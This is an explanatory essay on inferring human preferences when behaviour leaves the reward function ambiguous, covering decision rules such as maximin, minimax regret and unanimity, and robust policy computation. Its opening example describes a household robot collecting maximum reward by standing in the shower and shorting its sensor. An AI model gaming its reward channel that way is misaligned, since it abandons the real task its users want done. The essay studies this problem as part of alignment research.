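Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues first proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for agents whose reward signal may be false. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is this one or the one it gets for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to match, so the robot receives the same signals in both. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt the result by treating human behavior as the corrupted signal.

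*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem for regret as a share of the attainable value. In its example, a world has two states, and only one earns a reward. An agent that doesn't know which state earns the reward can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half of the attainable value whichever state it is.

### Evidence that never changes the odds

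Instead of guarding against the worst case, an agent could assign each reward function a probability and maximize the expected return. Armstrong points out a difficulty with this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the agent's observations. That ratio is always 1 when the hypotheses predict the same behavior, so an agent that starts with odds of four to one in favor of R over −R will have the same odds after watching the person for a lifetime.

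Armstrong compares this to a rival of general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would put it. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favor one over the other, and a physicist can use either. With preferences the choice matters, because an agent that maximizes R tries to bring about what an agent that maximizes −R tries to prevent. A reader of the post offered a less extreme example, in which a coffee drinker might prefer not to drink coffee but do it because of some limitation, and people might want heroin but fail to try it by mistake. Each of these claims fits how people behave, given a suitable account of human error.

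The prior therefore decides what the agent does. If the agent gives R a probability of *w* and −R the rest, the expected return of a policy π is

*w* V_R(π) − (1 − *w*) V_R(π) = (2*w* − 1) V_R(π).

The agent maximizes R if *w* is above one half and minimizes it if *w* is below one half. No amount of evidence about behavior moves *w* across one half.

### Assuming that people are roughly competent

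The reversed pair is implausible because people make mistakes but don't get everything backwards. A modest assumption to that effect is enough to exclude −R.

Suppose the person's regret under their true reward function is capped at ε. For any R, the person's regrets under R and −R add up to the spread of R, the difference between the best and worst possible returns. This is the sum from the proof above, applied to the person instead of the agent. If the spread is more than 2ε, at most one of R and −R can satisfy the cap. In the two-action example, someone who chooses a 73% of the time has a regret of 0.27 under R and 0.73 under −R, so a cap of 0.5 keeps R and excludes −R.

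The cap also makes copying the person a safe option. The person's regret is at most ε under every reward function left in the set, so an agent that copies the person in the same environment also has a regret of at most ε. The agent may still be unable to improve on the person with confidence, because the second degenerate reward function, which rewards doing exactly what the person does, satisfies any cap, and under it every departure from the person's behavior is a loss. The zero reward function also remains, but it does no harm to an agent that minimizes regret, since no action has any regret under it. A tight enough cap excludes the third degenerate reward function, under which the person does as badly as possible.

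Watching several people with different skill levels can narrow the set further. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) considers a racing team that can watch a top professional and weaker drivers. It assumes that the professional is optimal and that the team knows a cap on each weaker driver's shortfall. If the professional and a weaker driver take different actions, the professional's action must be at least as good as the weaker driver's, but better by no more than that driver's cap.

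The same method gives the upper limit on *k* that we couldn't get from the milk buyer's receipts. Suppose a housemate has the same values but buys dairy milk at the corner shop, and we know this mistake costs at most $2. Dairy milk is worse there by 0.30 + *k*, so *k* is at most 1.70. Poiani and colleagues note that a weaker demonstrator adds no information if they behave exactly like the optimal one, or if the cap on their shortfall is as large as the greatest possible shortfall.

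Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. They give each demonstrator a cap and keep the reward functions that satisfy all the caps. They tested the method in a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. From the set, the method selected the reward function that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy. The researchers then measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the selected reward function, which should be close to zero if the method has learned the task. This regret fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that assumes noisily rational behavior barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often.

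They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five software tools, using demonstrators who each understood only one. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers designed the demonstrators in these experiments, so they could choose suitable caps. For real people the caps are usually unknown, in which case Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose caps and tightening them while monitoring performance. This is a sensible way to tune an algorithm, but good test performance doesn't show that a cap is true.

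The demonstrations can't show that a cap is false either. A reward function that gives everything the same reward satisfies any collection of caps, so the set is never empty, however wrong the caps are. By contrast, the three clinicians' intervals could have failed to overlap, which would have refuted the assumption that linked them. Manski's law of decreasing credibility applies here without any such check. A smaller ε gives a smaller set, but that set is only as credible as the reasons for choosing the smaller ε.

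Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they contain judgments about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behavior, and observation alone cannot supply these judgments. People make them all the time, and often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. One option is to write these assumptions down and give them to the agent. People's statements about their own values can also help, but answering a question is also behavior, so the agent needs an assumption about how answers relate to values.

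### When the truth lies outside the set

A beginner who plays chess against a strong computer loses nearly every game. An observer who assumes a tight cap on the beginner's regret must conclude that the beginner doesn't much care about winning, which leaves a small set of reward functions that excludes the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this inference, since failing at an achievable goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail.

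In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, and they expect every practical model to be wrong somewhere. The important question is then whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

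In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers prove that this is not guaranteed in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if the orders are opposite. For any model in which behavior changes continuously with rewards, including the noisily rational one, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behavior can lead to an inferred reward function whose distance from the true one is close to 1. Suppose λ, the amount of noise in a person's choices, is 1. Someone who values a over b by 0.001 chooses a 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. An observer whose model is off by 0.05 percentage points can mistake one person for the other.

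Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, are just as dangerous on this measure. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and values a at 1 and b at 0, with no rewards afterwards. An observer who believes the factor is 0.95 might conclude that b brings a reward of 95 at once and a penalty of 100 one step later. This fits the person's behavior, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. An agent that plans with this reward function and the correct factor values b at 95 − 0.9 × 100 = 5, so it wrongly chooses b over a. If the agent also plans with 0.95, in the same environment, the two errors cancel. When the observer's factor is off by only 0.001, a reward of about 5,000 followed by a similar penalty has the same effect.

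These results are less alarming when rewards have a known limit. If no reward is larger than 2 in absolute value, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor distorts the comparison between a and b by only a few thousandths of a point. The distance that Skalse and Abate use does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so it can be large even when the person is nearly indifferent and the wrong choice does little harm. They suggest that restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of the problem, but the true reward function must then satisfy the restriction.

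Some errors are harmless. If the observer is wrong about λ, the inferred reward function is too large or too small by a constant factor, and the order of the policies stays the same. The milk buyer's λ mattered because the value of a dollar to the buyer was already known, so a wrong λ distorted *k* relative to the price instead of rescaling both. Skalse and Abate also cite some encouraging experimental evidence from a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human bias. They found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

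The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose the corner shop always sells out of dairy milk before the buyer arrives. The buyer would gladly pay $6 extra for it but takes oat milk because nothing else is left. The true *k* is −6, but the machine assumes that both cartons were on the shelf and infers that *k* is above −0.30. It then calculates that buying oat milk at the supermarket risks a regret of at most $1.10. That limit is correct for every reward function in the machine's set, but the actual regret is $6.80 because the set excludes the true reward function.

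Weaker assumptions reduce this danger, but they also let an observer learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats the early choices as optimal will misread them. The researchers assume only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer chose last. But the researchers also prove that no method can reliably learn how much worse the other options are. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first day might find every other genre worthless or like all genres equally.

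If the viewer instead becomes noisily rational over time, with a known λ, the observer can infer each choice's value from how often the viewer makes it, and its average error also shrinks. This stronger assumption is harder to defend because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, perfectly Boltzmann-rational behavior requires an exact estimate of every action's value, which people with limited time and attention don't have.

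Manski cautions that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has listed. The guarantee of a rule such as minimax regret doesn't extend to possibilities that nobody thought to include, which philosophers of science call unconceived alternatives. For the machine, the empty dairy shelf was one of these. Its designers could add empty shelves to the list, along with other explanations and looser caps on human error, but enlarging the set can never lower any policy's worst-case regret. If they keep adding until the set contains a high-stakes reward function and its negative, the machine again faces a worst-case regret of at least half the spread between that function's best and worst outcomes.

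## Rules for choosing when several reward functions remain

Suppose two reward functions, R1 and R2, still fit all the available evidence under the designers' assumptions. A family has asked its household machine to clear the garage and has gone on holiday. Under R1, the boxes hold junk and the family wants the space. Under R2, many of the boxes hold keepsakes. The machine can leave everything where it is (Stop), throw out only what is obviously broken (Careful), or empty the garage (Bold).

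| Action | Payoff under R1 | Payoff under R2 | Worst payoff | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Bold | 10 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Careful loses a point under R2 because some broken things are keepsakes. If the machine knew the true reward function, it would choose Bold or Stop. A machine that picks one reward function and acts as if it were true will therefore never choose Careful, although Careful gets more than half of the gain under R1 and loses little under R2.

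### Dominance and four rules beyond it

The payoffs in the table are expected returns, again written V_R. Action b weakly dominates action a if

V_R(b) ≥ V_R(a) for every R in the identified set, and V_R(b) > V_R(a) for at least one.

Manski says decision theorists agree that an agent should not choose a dominated option. A coin toss between Stop and Bold averages 5 under R1 and −4 under R2, so Careful dominates it. But none of the three actions in the table dominates another, so the agent needs a further rule to choose among them.

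An agent that can attach a probability P(R) to each reward function can maximize expected value:

max over a of Σ P(R) V_R(a).

If *p* is the probability of R1, Careful has an expected reward of 7*p* − 1 and Bold has 18*p* − 8. The agent picks Stop when *p* is below 1/7, Careful when it is between 1/7 and 7/11, and Bold when it is above 7/11. The argument for this rule is that it uses everything the agent believes, including how likely each reward function is and how much is at stake under it. The rule is also convenient to apply. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a probability-weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function, so ordinary methods for training an agent to maximize reward work unchanged.

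Without probabilities, the agent can look for an action that does tolerably well across the whole set. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, reads this as a guarantee about payoffs:

max over a of min over R of V_R(a).

It picks Stop, whose worst payoff is 0. Whatever the boxes hold, the family will come home to a garage no worse than the one it left. Leonard Savage, another founder of statistical decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic", and proposed minimax regret, the rule that Manski favors:

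min over a of max over R of [max over b of V_R(b) − V_R(a)].

Minimax regret picks Careful, whose largest regret is 4. Stop is safe if the boxes hold keepsakes, but it forgoes 10 if they hold junk, and maximin gives that loss no weight. Manski argues for the regret rule because it measures the damage done by not knowing the truth. It doesn't penalize an action for a bad payoff that no available action could have improved.

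The unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley. It starts from a default d and leaves it for another action a only if

V_R(a) > V_R(d) for every R in the identified set.

If Stop is the default, the machine stays with it, because Careful and Bold both do worse under R2. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) describes Bewley's own version, which uses a set of probability distributions and requires the new option to have the higher expected utility under all of them. If the set contains every distribution over the reward functions, the two versions agree. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the name by imagining that each distribution is one expert's opinion, so that one option ranks above another only if every expert prefers it. An agent that follows the rule can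 defend any departure from the default to anyone whose view is in the set.

But the choice then depends heavily on the default, and the rule doesn't ensure that the default is cautious. If Bold is the default because the family's previous machine always emptied the garage, the rule keeps Bold, since both alternatives have lower reward under R1. If Careful were the default, the rule would keep Careful.

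### Payoffs without a common zero or unit

Most decision theory assumes that the decision maker knows what they want but is unsure of the facts. A single welfare function then covers every case, so if a picnic is worth 11 in sunshine and 6 in rain, it is better in sunshine. When the values themselves are unknown, R1 and R2 each represent a complete set of preferences, and the numbers are only a way of writing those preferences down. Adding 12 to every payoff under R2, or multiplying every payoff by 20, doesn't change R2's ranking of actions or of gambles on actions.

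The rules don't all ignore these changes. The next table shows what each picks, without randomizing, when somebody rewrites R2 in an equivalent form.

| Change to R2 | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value at *p* = 1/2 | Unanimity, default Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | Careful | Careful | Stop |
| Add 12 | Careful | Careful | Careful | Stop |
| Add 20 | Bold | Careful | Careful | Stop |
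| Multiply by 20 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Multiply by 0.4 | Stop | Bold | Bold | Stop |

Adding 12 to every payoff under R2 gives Stop payoffs of 0 under R1 and 12 under R2, Careful 6 and 11, and Bold 10 and 4, so Careful has the best worst payoff. After adding 20 instead, every payoff under R2 is higher than every payoff under R1, so maximin ignores R2 and maximizes R1. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) regards this as the worst case for maximin, since the rule "neglects available information in a particularly strong way". Its example is a firm whose payoffs in a recession are all lower than any of its payoffs in a boom. That gap is a fact about the firm, but when values are unknown, the gap can come from an arbitrary choice of zero.

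One can remove the dependence on shifts by measuring every payoff from a reference point. Inverse reward design, for instance, needs such a point to plan for the worst case. The resulting rule depends on which point is chosen. If payoffs are measured from the default, maximin leaves the default exactly when the unanimity rule would, because an action has a positive worst payoff only if it beats the default under every reward function. If they are measured from the best available action, maximin becomes minimax regret. If they are measured from the worst available action, it becomes what Puppe and Schlag call maximin joy. In the garage example, Stop then scores 0 and 8, Careful 6 and 7, and Bold 10 and 0, so maximin joy picks Careful.

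None of this determines the unit in which each reward function is measured. Multiplying R2 by 20 raises Careful's regret under R2 from 1 to 20, more than Stop's regret of 10 under R1. For expected value, it has the same effect as making R2 twenty times as likely relative to R1, and it raises the probability of R1 needed to leave Stop from 1/7 to 10/13. Rescaling doesn't affect dominance or unanimity, because they compare actions only under the same reward function.

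### Proposals for a common scale

The obvious way to put the candidate reward functions on a common scale is to find something they all value equally, such as money, and use it as the unit. The milk buyer's reward functions all gave a dollar the same value, so the machine could compare their regrets directly.

When the candidates differ in more ways, however, the choice of unit can decide the outcome. The same problem arises under moral uncertainty, when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider someone torn between maximizing total wellbeing and maximizing average wellbeing. Suppose the stakes are set equal under the two theories in a world with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then far larger under the total view in almost every decision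 about population, so that view prevails even if the person thinks it improbable. If the stakes are instead set equal in a world of 10^100 people, the average view prevails almost every time.

Statistical normalization rescales each reward function by some measure of its own spread over a set of options, so that the spread is the same for all the functions. The simplest measure is the range from worst to best. In the garage example, the range is 10 under R1 and 8 under R2. After dividing by these ranges, the largest regrets are 1 for Stop, 0.4 for Careful and 1 for Bold, so the machine picks Careful regardless of how R2 was originally scaled.

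MacAskill and colleagues reject the range because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory that caps value at ten billion happy lives and limits disvalue to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into the permissible and the forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if she gives absolutism only 0.000001%.

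They prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They base this on "equal say", the principle that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions. A function that scores every option the same has no influence, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. If there are *n* options, each function is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and its straight-line distance from the nearest uniform function is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Other distance measures favor equalizing the range or the average distance from the median. A separate argument also supports the variance, based on how much a small increase in a theory's probability would improve decisions by that theory's own standard. In the garage example, Careful again has the smallest maximum regret under variance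 normalization.

Over which options should one measure the spread? If it is only the options in the current decision, choices can go in circles. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three theories:

| Option | Theory with probability 0.4 | Theory with probability 0.3 | Theory with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalization preserves only which one each theory ranks higher. The agent therefore chooses B over A (0.7 against 0.3), C over B (0.7 against 0.3) and A over C (0.6 against 0.4). Measuring spread over every option the agent might ever face avoids this cycle, but it requires a prior probability for each option. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people often have little idea where a given option falls in such a distribution. They defend the method as a standard of correctness,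 not a procedure to follow, which makes it less useful to someone who has to program a machine.

A deeper objection is that more is at stake under some values than others. Critics argue that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. In the milk example, normalizing over the two cartons at the supermarket sets the thrifty buyer's 80 cents and the allergic buyer's $4.20 both to 1, so minimax regret no longer favors oat milk. Normalization erases the difference in stakes that made oat milk the safe purchase. It therefore looks like a last resort for reward functions that share no unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes a compromise along these lines, combining comparable theories by expected value first and using another method only between the groups that remain.

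When the reward functions come from several people, normalization is also vulnerable to lying. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the normalization work, states that every normalization of this kind has this weakness unless one function dictates the outcome. The post also concludes that, in a certain sense, the search for a principled method failed.

### Splitting and randomizing

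So far the machine has had to pick one action outright. Manski has studied what changes when a planner can give different people different treatments. Suppose a manufacturer can ship its machines with setting A, which it knows will satisfy half of all households, or setting B, which will satisfy somewhere between 20% and 90%. Both figures are on one scale, so the trouble with units does not arise. Maximin puts everyone on A, since 0.5 is better than 0.2. Minimax regret divides the households. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds for each setting, the share that gets B is

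(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)] = (0.9 − 0.5) / [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.2)] = 4/7.

If B's true rate is 0.9, the 3/7 of households on A each lose 0.4 in expected satisfaction. If it is 0.2, the 4/7 on B each lose 0.3. The average loss across all households is about 0.17 either way, compared with a possible 0.4 if everyone gets A or 0.3 if everyone gets B. Manski compares splitting the households to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. With two options and real doubt about which is better, the minimax-regret choice is always some split between them.

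A single machine can imitate a division by randomizing. If it plays Bold with probability *q* and Careful otherwise, its expected regret is 4(1 − *q*) under R1 and 1 + 7*q* under R2. At *q* = 3/11, both equal 32/11, or about 2.9, which is lower than Careful's maximum regret of 4. An agent that maximizes expected value never needs to randomize, as Manski shows, because a mixture's expected value can't exceed that of the best action in it. Randomizing sometimes helps under maximin. It doesn't help in the original garage, since every action but Stop loses under R2. But if we add 12 to R2, Careful has its lowest payoff under R1 and Bold has its lowest under R2, and playing Bold with probability 5/11 raises the guaranteed expected payoff from 6 to about 7.8.

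Manski notes that splitting a population and randomizing one choice are mathematically the same problem, but they can be very different for an agent. A manufacturer with 1,100 machines in garages like this one can set 300 to Bold and 800 to Careful, which guarantees an average regret of at most 32/11. A single machine that draws lots does so only once, so 32/11 is just its expected regret. If the boxes hold keepsakes, it has a 3/11 chance of destroying them all, with a regret of 8, twice the largest regret possible under Careful. Randomizing protects against an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities and, before the draw, picks the reward function that hurts it most, but the family is not such an opponent.

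Splitting therefore suits repeated choices that involve the same doubt and whose losses add up evenly, such as choosing between two brands of milk every week, but not a choice where a single bold act does all the damage. Someone who dislikes large regrets more than proportionately will also randomize less. For example, if the machine minimized its largest expected *squared* regret, it would play Bold about 19% of the time instead of 27%.

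Squaring has a different effect on a planner who divides a population on the basis of a limited sample. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, consider a trial whose subjects may respond differently from the people the planner will treat. With ordinary regret, the best rule gives everyone the same treatment unless the identified set is wide relative to the sampling error. With squared regret, the best rule always splits, and treats the share

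exp(2*a*·*t*) / (exp(2*a*·*t*) + 1).

Here *t* is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. The number *a* is 1.23 when sampling error is the only uncertainty left by the trial, and it falls as the identified set widens. For *t* = 1, the planner treats 92% of people when *a* is 1.23, and 73% when a wider set lowers *a* to 0.5. The share treated approaches one half as the trial becomes less informative.

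### The axioms each rule gives up

Another way to compare the rules is to list properties that any sensible rule should have and check which ones each rule lacks. John Milnor took this approach early on in *Games Against Nature* (1951), where he studied criteria for decisions against an indifferent opponent. Puppe and Schlag restate the axioms, and the garage example is enough to show where each rule fails.

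The unanimity rule cannot rank some pairs of options, such as Stop and Careful, so it needs a default.

Maximin violates independence, the requirement that a choice should not depend on events the agent can't influence. Suppose there is an even chance that a relative will take over the garage before the machine starts. If that happens, the result is worth 0 under R1 and 10 under R2, whatever the machine had planned. Averaged over the two possibilities, Stop is now worth 0 under R1 and 5 under R2, Careful 3 and 4.5, and Bold 5 and 1. Maximin switches from Stop to Careful, although the machine's decision matters only if the relative stays away, and in that case each option is worth the same as before. The problem with shifts therefore arises even when everyone agrees on the scale.

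Minimax regret satisfies independence but violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose a dealer offers to buy the house contents along with the boxes, and accepting would pay 15 under R1 and −20 under R2. The machine will refuse, since the regret from accepting could be 20. But the offer raises the best payoff under R1 from 10 to 15, so Careful's largest regret becomes 9 while Bold's stays at 8, and the machine now chooses Bold and empties the garage. Anyone who can add options therefore has some power to steer such an agent. Puppe and Schlag's version of the axioms limits this power by letting an added option disturb the ranking only if it is strictly the best available under some reward function. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats these reversals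 as the behavioral sign of ambiguity.

Expected value passes both tests, but it requires probabilities for the candidates. If the machine gives them equal weight, it picks Careful. Suppose a designer then notices that R1 comes in two variants, which agree about the garage but disagree about the garden. Equal weights for the three candidates give the two variants a combined probability of 2/3, which is above 7/11, so the machine picks Bold. Equal weighting therefore violates the axiom that listing a possibility twice should change nothing. Unequal weights can fix this, but they violate symmetry, the requirement that a rule not favor one candidate over another because of its label. Equal weights are especially arbitrary here because an identified set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, with no natural way to count them.

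These failures follow from a result by Puppe and Schlag. It applies when payoffs under the different candidates overlap, and it covers rules that rank all options, respect dominance and symmetry, ignore duplicates, never disfavor mixtures of equally good options and have no sudden jumps. No such rule both ignores irrelevant alternatives and satisfies full independence. Maximin is the only one that ignores irrelevant alternatives and satisfies a weak form of independence, which covers only unavoidable outcomes that have the same payoff under every candidate. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies full independence and ignores added options that are never uniquely best.

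When values are unknown, independence seems the harder one to give up. A rule that violates it can change its choice because of a meaningless constant, whereas the regret rule changes its choice because of an option that somebody could take. But symmetry presupposes that a 10 under R1 and a 10 under R2 are comparable, and Puppe and Schlag stress that even the regret rule needs this comparability, although it uses only differences. Without a common scale, neither theorem gives a reason to adopt the rule it describes.

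### When the agent knows something about the odds

Bayesians object that maximin and minimax regret ignore what the machine knows about the odds. Suppose it has good reason to be 99% sure that the boxes hold junk. Bold then has an expected value of 9.82, Careful 5.93 and Stop 0. Maximin still picks Stop and minimax regret still picks Careful, as they would if the odds were reversed. Minimax regret also implies a probability of its own when mixtures are allowed. Only an agent with *p* = 7/11 would be willing to mix Careful and Bold, so a machine that plays the 3/11 mixture acts as if it held that belief. The number comes from the payoffs, not from evidence about the family. If someone multiplies R2 by 20, the best mixture is of Stop and Careful, and the implied belief changes to 10/13.

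Whether a rule should use the 99% figure depends on where it came from. If the manufacturer has interviewed families with similar garages, the figure is evidence, and a rule that ignores it is worse for doing so. Often there is no such evidence. Armstrong's point about odds that never change then applies, and the designer's starting probability determines whether the machine is Careful (at 0.6) or Bold (at 0.7).

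The agent can use a range of probabilities instead of a precise one or none at all. Manski mentions this option for planners with partial beliefs, and the best-known version is the maximin rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. It picks the option whose lowest expected value, over a set of probability distributions, is highest. If the machine accepts only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest expected values are 0 for Stop, 1.1 for Careful and −2.6 for Bold, so it picks Careful. Bewley's rule also leaves Stop for Careful, because Careful's expected value, 7*p* − 1, is positive throughout the range. The largest expected regret is 6 for Stop, 2.8 for Careful and 5.6 for Bold, so minimizing it also selects Careful, and rules that disagreed under complete ignorance now agree.

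Unanimity and maximin are also related in theory. Unanimity over a set of distributions leaves some pairs unranked, and Echenique and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two co-authors on how to extend it to a maximin rule that ranks every pair. Echenique and colleagues study a more conservative rule, under which an agent leaves the default only if the new option's lowest expected value is above the default's highest. If Bold were the default, the agent would keep it, because Careful's lowest value of 1.1 is below Bold's highest of 2.8, even though Careful is better than Bold at every *p* from 0.3 to 0.6. Echenique and colleagues offer the rule as a model of people who can't reason case by case, and a machine that can compute both values at each *p* doesn't need it.

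A range also reduces what the designers have to find out. They can justify switching from Stop to Careful without knowing the exact probability that the boxes hold junk, as long as they have good grounds for thinking it is above 1/7. That threshold depends on the scale in the table. If keepsakes matter 20 times as much as the table says, the threshold rises to 10/13.

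## Computing policies that hold up under every remaining reward

The garage problem has only three actions and two reward functions, so it fits in a small table. But a task with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies, and its identified set usually contains infinitely many reward functions. An agent therefore needs a way to find a robust policy without comparing every policy under every reward function.

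### A game between a policy and a reward function

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) studies MDPs with imprecise rewards. The agent knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but knows only that the reward function r lies in a set R defined by linear inequalities. One inequality might require a clean kitchen to be worth at least as much as a clean hall, and two more might limit the penalty for a broken vase to between 5 and 20 points.

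Let f list how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later occasions for less. The policy's return is then r·f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. Its largest regret over the set is

max over r in R of max over g of (r·g − r·f),

where g ranges over all policies. Minimax regret asks for the f that makes this number smallest. Regan and Boutilier describe the problem as a game. The agent commits to f, and an adversary then picks the reward function that makes f look worst, along with the best policy g for that reward function.

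The set of remaining rewards has to be bounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs a problem with an unbounded set in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule ranks good and bad policies equally. The rebuilt two-action example had the same problem until we assumed that the reward for each step was between -2 and 2 points.

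Even when R is bounded, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The difficulty lies in finding the reward that maximizes a policy's regret. The regret of f is V(r) − r·f, where V(r) is the best possible return under r. Because V is a maximum of linear functions, regret is convex in r and reaches its maximum at a corner of R. If 40 rewards can each vary within their own interval, R has 2^40 corners, about a trillion. Maximin, the rule that ignored the harm of leaving the garage uncleared, is easier to compute because it only requires minimizing r·f over r, which is linear in r, and linear programming can then find the best policy.

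The minimax-regret policy is easy to compute when there are only a few candidate reward functions. With a hundred, the agent can solve an ordinary MDP for each to get V(r), then find the policy with one linear program. But if the hundred are a sample from a larger set, the guarantee covers only the sample, which may omit the reward function under which the policy's regret is highest.

### Shortening the adversary's list

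Regan and Boutilier list policies instead of corners. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some reward function in R. The adversary always compares f with a nondominated policy, so the agent can leave all other policies off the list. R is convex, so if it contains R1 and R2, it also contains every weighted average of them. In the garage, this makes all three actions nondominated, because Careful is best for averages that give R1 a weight between 1/7 and 7/11.

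Given the list, the agent can find its policy by alternating moves with an adversary that picks the reward. Suppose the agent starts with Bold. The adversary picks R2, under which Stop would have been better by 8. To guard against R2 alone, the agent switches to Stop. The adversary then picks R1, under which Bold would have been better by 10. To guard against both rewards, the agent switches to the earlier mixture of Careful and Bold, whose largest expected regret is 32/11. No remaining reward gives a larger expected regret than that, so the search ends. Each agent move requires one linear program, and each adversary move requires one small linear program per nondominated policy.

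On random problems with three to seven states, this method was about ten times faster than Regan and Boutilier's earlier one. Xu and Mannor's single large linear program took more than 100 seconds once there were over a thousand nondominated policies.

Finding the nondominated policies in the first place takes longer. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with one of them, tries changing its action in a single state, and looks for a reward function in R under which the change beats everything found so far. If there is one, the algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward function. The time this takes depends much more on how many numbers describe the reward function than on how many states there are. With 64 states, the averages over 20 random problems were:

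| Unknown numbers in the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Eight numbers is not many to describe what a household wants. The exact method suits tasks where people care about only a few features, however large the environment is.

An incomplete list of policies may be enough. Suppose that for every reward function in R, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best possible return. Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret computed from the list is then too low by at most ε, and that the largest regret of the resulting policy is within 2ε of the smallest achievable. In problems with 256 states and six unknown numbers, a list of 500 policies brought the error in the computed regret below 2%. Building the list took just under two hours on average,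 but it only has to be done once. Solving for the robust policy afterwards took less than 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat each time the user answers a question about their preferences.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up the search by using Ng and Russell's inequalities. Each nondominated policy is optimal throughout a flat-sided region of reward functions. The algorithm computes the sides of one region, steps across each into the neighboring region, and continues until it finds no new policies. In their tests, it was faster by orders of magnitude. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, but that number can be enormous, since in the worst case every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function.

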